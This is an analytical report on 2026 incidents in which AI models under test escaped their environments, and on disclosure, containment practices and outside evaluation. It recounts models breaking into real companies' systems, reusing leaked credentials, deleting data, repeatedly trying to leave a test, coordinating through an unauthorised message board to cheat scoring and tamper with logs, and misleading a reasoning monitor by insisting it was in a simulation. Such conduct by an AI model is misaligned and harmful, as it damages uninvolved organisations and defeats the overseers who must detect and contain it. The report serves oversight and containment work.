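AISI's detection was much faster than Irregular's, partly through luck. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alarm, which went off because a model used a type of connection that looks suspicious on almost any network. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. A model that kept to ordinary web traffic might have continued longer.

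AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after containing the incident. It is less clear when it told Anthropic. It also notified the software platform GitHub before publishing its report, and contacted other affected parties. The six-day delay probably did little damage, since AISI had stopped the tests, although both developers' models were also being tested elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a credential that another developer's model had left in public view. Neither developer could have worked this out from its own records, so both depended on AISI for a full account.

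### Questions from Congress and a fourth incident

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and months the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents, and had not described its rules for telling its leadership, affected parties and the government about an incident. He also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment.

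Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether either company had kept network logs, and whose job it was to read them. This is probably the most useful question in the letter. If the logs existed and nobody read them, the remedy is to assign someone to do so, but that would not help if nobody kept logs.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside organisation's systems in January during another of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in its July search, and staff found them in August while gathering material for outside investigators. It is unclear whether they found the incident before or after the company replied to Casar on 24 August.

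According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model in the January run accidentally made its task impossible, then tried and failed eight times to leave the test before it attacked a real machine. Nobody saw these failed attempts, although they are easy to detect automatically. If one had ended the run or alerted a person, the attack would probably not have happened.

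Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. The wider search provides much better evidence than the first review, though it relies on one of Anthropic's models to judge the others.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database. According to the September report, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Unlike theft, deletion means the company that owned the data has to work out what is missing.

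Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the July incidents, because nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported tests in which its filters would have blocked all three incidents. But one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, treated the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true. A record of network traffic would not depend on the model's written reasoning.

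### What METR found at OpenAI

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that OpenAI's models coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

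According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 copies of the models used the board between 7 and 13 July, each in its own isolated environment. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the test. They then worked for days to make the scoring system accept their answers, and tried to tamper with logs in the process. RAND meant its advice to keep logs that nobody can edit for dishonest people, but it evidently applies to models too.

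The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. As Casar pointed out, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw the models communicating without permission in late May, about a month before that period began, and that nobody escalated it. The investigators' report is therefore good evidence about how the models behaved, but it does not explain why an early suspicion went no further inside the company.

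Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, still criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Six days of work on a company's premises is much less access than that. However, the investigators published within about six weeks of the attack, while other companies could still use what they had learned.

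METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. AISI also said it would work with METR on an independent review. Preparing for METR's investigation had already led Anthropic to find the January incident, so the prospect of outside review was useful before the reviewers had reported anything.

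METR has proposed that companies routinely log every case in which a model clearly violates its developer's or user's intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, in which Claude got around access restrictions or ran commands on someone else's server. Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, none of which were processed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

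In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

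The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, checked their records and found that the site had marked it as spam and never passed it on to investigators. They announced the incident before Anthropic's report and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

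The full delay was 81 days. For 72 of them, Anthropic did not know what its model had done, and for the other nine it knew but had not told the police. The police are right about both parts. Better monitoring would have shortened the 72 days, but Anthropic chose to wait the other nine, which is difficult to defend when the message was to a police force about a murder. Anthropic was investigating other cases at the time and may have wanted to contact everyone together, but it could have sent the police a short correction first.

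This incident also shows that what a company finds depends on what it searches for. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing as severe as the four known break-ins. The false tip does not contradict that statement, because it was less severe than a break-in. But the Philadelphia police would have wanted to know about it, and a search for intrusions may not have covered a form that any visitor could submit.

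Anthropic stopped the testing process behind the tip when it discovered the problem and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It withheld most of the affected organisations' names, in some cases at their request. On the day of the report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

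Other incidents became public without the developer's help. OpenAI's models took over a German-language wiki and several other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until journalists reported it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In a comparison of recent cases, Mehraj and Jayaprakash describe days of activity at the cloud company Modal Labs, which OpenAI detected only after someone had contained it and informed the FBI.

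### What the delays cost

| Incident | How someone found it | From start to discovery | From discovery to notice of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unclear; Hugging Face announced it first | Nine days at most, counted from 7 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents at Irregular | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Three days, and longer for one organisation |
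| Anthropic's January incident | Gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Unknown; complete by 9 September |
| Google's incident | Irregular told Google in late July | Two to three months | Unknown |
| AISI's incident | AISI's security monitoring | Three days | About a week for GitHub |
| False police tip | Anthropic discovered it | 72 days | Nine days |

Most of the lost time passed before anyone knew of a problem. The delay mainly harmed the organisations whose systems the models had entered. Opus 4.7 got in through basic weaknesses that other intruders could also have used, and until the company was warned, it had no reason to fix them or change its credentials. An earlier warning would have helped the company even if the model had done nothing else.

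The delay in Philadelphia did little harm because a spam filter stopped the tip from reaching detectives. Otherwise, they could have spent weeks pursuing a witness who didn't exist while Anthropic held the transcript showing the tip was false.

OpenAI's failure to escalate the warning in late May was probably the most damaging delay. About six weeks later, the models used their message board to attack Hugging Face. An investigation might not have prevented the attack, since unauthorised messages between test models may have seemed odd but harmless, but the company would at least have been examining the right models.

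The seven weeks between Anthropic's disclosure and Google's did a different kind of damage by leaving officials with incomplete evidence about whether the main danger lay in the models or in the testing vendors. For much of that time, people read about what appeared to be separate breakouts at different companies. Developers have some excuse for caution, because a disclosure can expose a victim's weaknesses or invite a lawsuit. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could lead to a prosecution. These are reasons to leave out names and technical details, but they hardly explain why Google could not have confirmed its involvement in August, when OpenAI and Meta did.

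Early disclosure also risks mistakes. Anthropic published a week after starting its review, missed one incident and had to revise its explanation. Disclosing early was still worth the error. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. If OpenAI had said nothing until then, Anthropic might not have started looking in July, and Irregular's other clients might not have heard of the open connection until the autumn.

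### A duty to warn every client

Irregular was the only company that worked with all four developers, so only Irregular could tell them all. It seems to have done this quickly. OpenAI heard two days after Irregular did, so a rule requiring notice to every client within 24 hours would have saved only a day. The case is therefore weak evidence that such a rule would have made much difference to the developers.

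The case for it is stronger for the organisations that the models entered. Models from several developers had attacked the website with the shared name. Its owner could have heard from Anthropic on 27 July, repaired the damage from four runs, and still not known that other companies' models had attacked it too. Only Irregular could give the owner a complete list of intrusions. When each developer is responsible for notifying its own victims, one can also easily assume that another has already done so.

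The next vendor may also be slower to disclose a fault. Irregular had a reason to speak up because Anthropic already knew and was about to publish. A vendor that found a fault nobody else knew about might be tempted to fix it quietly or tell only its largest client. State law is little help because nobody was injured and the duties fall on developers rather than testers.

Confidentiality is the main objection. A warning that another client's model has attacked a real company could reveal that a rival has an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. METR, an outside tester, places a developer's internal incidents in its most sensitive category of information, together with model designs and release dates (METR, 2026). A vendor that shared such incidents freely would soon lose the access it needs.

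Irregular could have given every developer a useful warning without identifying another client or its models. The warning could have said that an environment the developer had used between certain dates was connected to the internet, and that the developer should stop its tests and check its records. The affected organisation would need more detail, including dates and what the models took or deleted, but not the unreleased models' names.

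A developer that received a false alarm would lose some hours of testing, which would be a nuisance, particularly with only two or three days left before a release. A vendor might also avoid investigating an odd log entry if doing so could oblige it to alert every client. Starting the reporting deadline at reasonable suspicion, as New York's law does for developers, would reduce that temptation.

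On balance, developers should all put the same clause in their testing contracts, requiring the vendor to notify every client that used the faulty environment and every organisation whose systems a model entered. As the vendor's customers, they have the bargaining power to do this. A shared clause would also protect the vendor, because no client could complain that the vendor had warned the client's rivals when every contract required it.

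## Since August 2026: new conditions for partners and closer outside assessment

On 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real companies from Irregular's test environment, Anthropic published practices for outside testers. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. One wrong setting had therefore been enough to give a model with reduced safeguards access to the open internet.

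### What Anthropic asks of its testers

Anthropic gives two general reasons for the new practices. One is that testers use models with reduced safeguards. The other is that hacking tests reward a model for persisting and getting around obstacles, and testers run these tests many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur.

By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's own API. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its task. This exception allows for the realistic tests that Irregular considers necessary.

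API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't give a separate reason for this, but a model that can read a key might use it to start copies of itself outside the test, or leave it where someone else can find it, as happened at AISI.

Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise this test, which should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot complete a task often looks for other routes, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in January.

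Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Finally, software should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope during the test. If a run goes out of scope, the software should end it and alert a person. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

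These layers could reduce the risk considerably. Suppose a tester sets up one environment in 50 wrongly, the check before the run catches 90% of the errors, and the live monitor stops 90% of the runs that get past the check. The chance of an uncontrolled run is then

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/5,000.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular about the environment can make them fail together. A person who checks the environment against the wrong specification will approve it, and a monitor that uses the same specification will raise no alarm. A written agreement on what the environment should allow is therefore at least as important as the software.

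### Whom the practices cover

The practices apply in full to partners that run hacking tests in their own sandboxes or with their own agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. They do not apply to customers who use public models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. In August, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. The practices do not cover contractors on human-feedback platforms either, although some of them had used an unreleased model without permission that spring.

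ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the practices as a requirement, but Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" testers to commit to them. The difference may not matter much, since Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests with the practices in place and can refuse access to anyone who ignores them. However, Anthropic did not explain how it would check compliance.

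The practices are weakest on how soon incidents must be reported. The monitor alerts a person, but Anthropic set no deadline for that person to tell Anthropic, the tester's other clients or the owner of an affected system, so a tester could follow every published practice and still take a week to report a break-in.

### Changes inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In early April, Anthropic had begun a larger effort to secure its own systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

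As part of this effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, a form of egress control. Anthropic published no figures, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the reduction. A default block can also have exceptions, which someone has to review. In July, one of Anthropic's internal processes still had enough web access for Claude to send the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

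By Anthropic's account, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company had made its own network safer, but a vendor's environment remained open to the internet. In August it added software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action and alerts a person.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, credential handling, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI also promised clearer rules for notification and escalation. It planned to bring together testers, national institutes and other developers, and to contribute to a paper Irregular was writing on containment.

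Since then, OpenAI has published its report on the Hugging Face incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has committed the company to giving independent evaluators much deeper access. OpenAI does not appear to have published the notification and escalation rules. It may have written them into its contracts, where other developers and the owners of affected systems cannot see them.

### How security limits scrutiny

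Every limit on outsiders' access also limits what they can learn about a developer. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. The pause protected other companies' systems, but it also kept outside testers from looking for dangers in the models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, the day after it published the new practices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before the launch, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that similar organisations in the United States did get access. British officials feared that American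 developers were becoming protectionist.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. AISI's own incident in July may have played a part, but there is no public evidence that it did. When the developer decides who gets access, outsiders cannot easily tell a security concern from a wish to avoid a critical tester.

The security concern can be real. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had been for an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

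### One row of the RUSI matrix

RUSI's May 2026 framework is meant to match security measures to the kind of access a tester needs. Hurel and colleagues built a matrix with types of access in the rows and security risks in the columns. The row for asking a model questions and reading its answers covers most outside testing. The table below shows that row's ratings and some of the recommended controls for each risk.

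| Risk | Rating | How it could arise | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Distillation | Review session logs; limit use of the API |
| Reconstruction of its design | Low | Probing to map its abilities | Review patterns of questions |
| Alteration of the model | Not applicable | – | – |
| Bypass of safety controls | High | Study of what the model refuses | Limit the testing period; agree how to disclose weaknesses |
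| Use of the model for harm | Medium | Spread of findings about dangerous abilities | Vet testers; report such abilities within an agreed number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Unintended disclosure of safety weaknesses | Train staff; require notice of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Leaked or shared test accounts | Use hardware keys; assess the tester's security first |
| Access that outlasts the work | Medium | An account that stays open | Make credentials expire; look for dormant accounts |

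A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this type of access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings describe how much the access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack would do, so a developer that reads "medium" as "moderate harm" could underprotect a model whose theft would be a disaster.

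Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to the developer and nearly all the other controls to the developer and tester jointly. This makes sense because only the developer can make an API key expire, and only the tester can see that two of its employees share an account.

The row fits a reduced-safeguard model less well. Such a model has few safety controls left to bypass, so the "high" rating is not very informative, while the "medium" rating for harmful use looks too low. A developer should rate the version the tester will receive.

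The matrix also has a larger gap, which became obvious only after its publication. It does not cover a model that leaves its test environment and attacks an uninvolved party. Hurel and colleagues deliberately concentrated on risks that people cause or make worse, and the row that includes network access has ratings for only two risks: hidden instructions in outside content, and tools that give an attacker lasting access. They call the matrix a living document, and after the summer's incidents it needs a column for attacks that a model starts itself.

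### Wider access with stronger safeguards

In a January 2026 paper, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that testers with too little time or context can overstate a model's dangerous abilities as well as miss them. They consider access to the model, information about it, and the time available separately, because a tester with deep access for three days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month.

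They match three levels of access to the standards in the EU's code of practice. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, while grey-box access with substantial information might suit a model significantly more capable than the last. They reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for very large advances or when a release decision depends on the result.

Their technical safeguards include interfaces that let testers run some grey-box and white-box analyses without direct access to the weights. Encrypted file transfers would protect documents, audit trails would record what each tester opened, and temporary accounts would expire automatically. The legal safeguards are confidentiality agreements, engagement letters, and rules of engagement that state what the tester may do. For the most sensitive material, they suggest physical measures such as personnel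 screening, escorts and on-site reading rooms.

Other industries already use many of these measures, which is good evidence that they are feasible. But they take staff time, and a developer preparing a release may have little to spare. Some of the newer technical tools are also slow or awkward with very large models. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate everything each time.

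### Assessment from inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) took the physical safeguards much further. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work in the developer's offices, usually on its devices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They test internal systems directly, interview staff and read internal records, so they can compare what the developer claims with what it does.

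METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. The later investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. OpenAI extended it from two days to six, but the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly.

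Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, because a developer's models, permissions and monitoring change too quickly for occasional visits. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take their findings to a named senior employee. Serious or unresolved findings would go to the board and, as the practice matures, the most serious unresolved concerns would also go to a government body.

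Developers adopted the idea quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it on 12 September. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

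### Inside the building or outside it

An embedded assessment differs considerably from the usual arrangement, in which a developer gives a tester remote access to a model.

| | Testing in the tester's environment | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Depends partly on the tester's defences | The developer controls devices and rooms, but evaluators see more secrets |
| Independence | The tester designs the tests and keeps its own records | Evaluators can check claims against practice, but rely on the developer's systems |
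| Cost | Often days or weeks; the tester maintains the environment | Vetting, workspace and staff time, possibly all year |
| Ability to report | The tester knows less and can usually describe its own tests | Evaluators know more, but much of it is confidential |

Embedded assessment probably protects the developer's secrets better, because nobody has to send credentials for an unreleased model to another company, and evaluators can work on devices that prevent them from copying files. Evaluators may still overhear or remember a training method. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor, a restriction that many of the developer's own employees do not face.

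Having evaluators work inside the company does much less to contain the model. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment. An embedded evaluator who runs a hacking test therefore needs the same sealed sandbox and live monitoring as one working elsewhere.

Independence is harder to judge. Evaluators who spend months beside a developer's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company review their findings. More than 100 researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

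Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it wants pooled or government money to pay for such work in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Faculty, the much smaller unit doing the work, could depend far more on Anthropic's money. Accenture also helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other business.

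METR pays for its own work and accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. There are so few qualified evaluators that banning all such ties would leave almost nobody to do the work. Disclosing the ties and using several evaluators whose ties differ seems more realistic.

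Embedded assessment mainly requires assessors' time, which is scarce. METR's pilot took three person-weeks. A permanent team of three, each working 46 weeks a year, would use 138 person-weeks annually, 46 times as much. Those assessors would then have less time for smaller developers, which may have weaker security and receive less public attention.

Remote testers often have limited freedom to publish. OpenAI supports more detailed publications by its outside testers after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The investigators embedded at OpenAI worked under a broader restriction, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the project. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control. They would also state whether a redaction affected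 their conclusions, which is especially useful because they can do so without revealing the developer's secrets.

The two methods work best together because embedded evaluators can find out whether a safeguard runs where the developer thinks it does, and remote testers can repeat a test on systems the developer does not control. However, the minimum scope that Charnock and colleagues recommend covers monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment, but does not specifically include vendors. An embedded team with only that scope might never have looked at the human-feedback platforms where Anthropic's biology filters were missing.

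### Proposals before Congress

So far, developers have decided whom to admit and on what terms. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that could change this, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

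The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal most relevant to embedded assessment because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not need a developer's invitation or money, but they would give the government detailed knowledge of several companies' secrets, which would make the government's own security more important.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to check a testing vendor's environment before a model entered it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would have little effect before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed them immediately.

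Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a developer could not avoid government scrutiny by declining a voluntary test. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills, like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, will expire unless they are enacted before this Congress ends in January.

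### A worked arrangement for one outside tester

Suppose a six-person firm tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards over ten working days. The testers ask it questions and give it hacking tasks through an API, but have no access to its weights. The arrangement below combines current practice with the proposals. The hours and retention periods are illustrative.

| Step | Arrangement | Status in December 2026 |
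|---|---|---|
| Screening | The developer assesses the firm's security, and the firm vets all six people | Proposed as a shared standard |
| Confidentiality | Both sides sign an agreement that exempts protected disclosures | Agreements are practice; a standard exemption is proposed |
| Legal protection | The developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope | Proposed |
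| Accounts | Each person has a named account with a hardware key, open eight hours a day and expiring after day ten | Proposed as a shared standard |
| Environment | The sandbox has no internet access by default, and API keys stay outside it | Practice for Anthropic's hacking tests |
| Checks | The firm verifies the sandbox, has the model try to escape, and confirms that each task is solvable | Practice for Anthropic's hacking tests |
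| Scope | Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Practice for Anthropic's hacking tests |
| Monitoring | Software ends any run that goes out of scope and alerts a person | Practice for Anthropic's hacking tests |
| Notice of incidents | The firm tells the developer within an hour, and other clients and affected organisations within 24 hours | Proposed; no common deadline exists |
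| Publication | The developer reviews the report but may remove only sensitive details | Review is practice; the narrow limit is proposed |
| Withdrawal | Accounts close automatically, the firm deletes its copies, and the developer keeps sealed logs for a year | Proposed |

The limited hours cut the six accounts' exposure over a fortnight by about 76%, from 2,016 account-hours to 480. If tests must run overnight, the firm can leave the automated run going without keeping everyone's login open.

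On day four, at 10:00, the monitor detects a connection to an unknown address and ends the run. By 10:30 an engineer has confirmed that the model entered a real company's server. The firm stops all similar tests, saves its logs and calls the developer before 11:00, and the developer suspends the API key. By 10:00 the next day, the firm has told the server's owner what the model did. It has also told its other clients which environment was faulty and on which dates, without naming the developer or the model. A developer that has signed the EU code prepares its own report to the AI Office, which is due within five days if the breach is serious.

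The warnings that summer took days. A call could come within an hour, but some calls will be false alarms. The firm should be able to call without admitting fault, and the developer should pay for the lost testing time if the suspicion was reasonable. Otherwise the firm has a reason to investigate quietly until it is certain.

The accounts close automatically at the end of day ten. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms that require the tester to destroy its data. This protects the developer's secrets but could destroy evidence, such as the old transcripts in which Anthropic found its January incident. The developer should keep the transcripts and network logs in sealed storage after the firm deletes its copies. The firm can keep a digital fingerprint of those files, a short code that reveals nothing about the files' contents but stops matching if anyone alters them.
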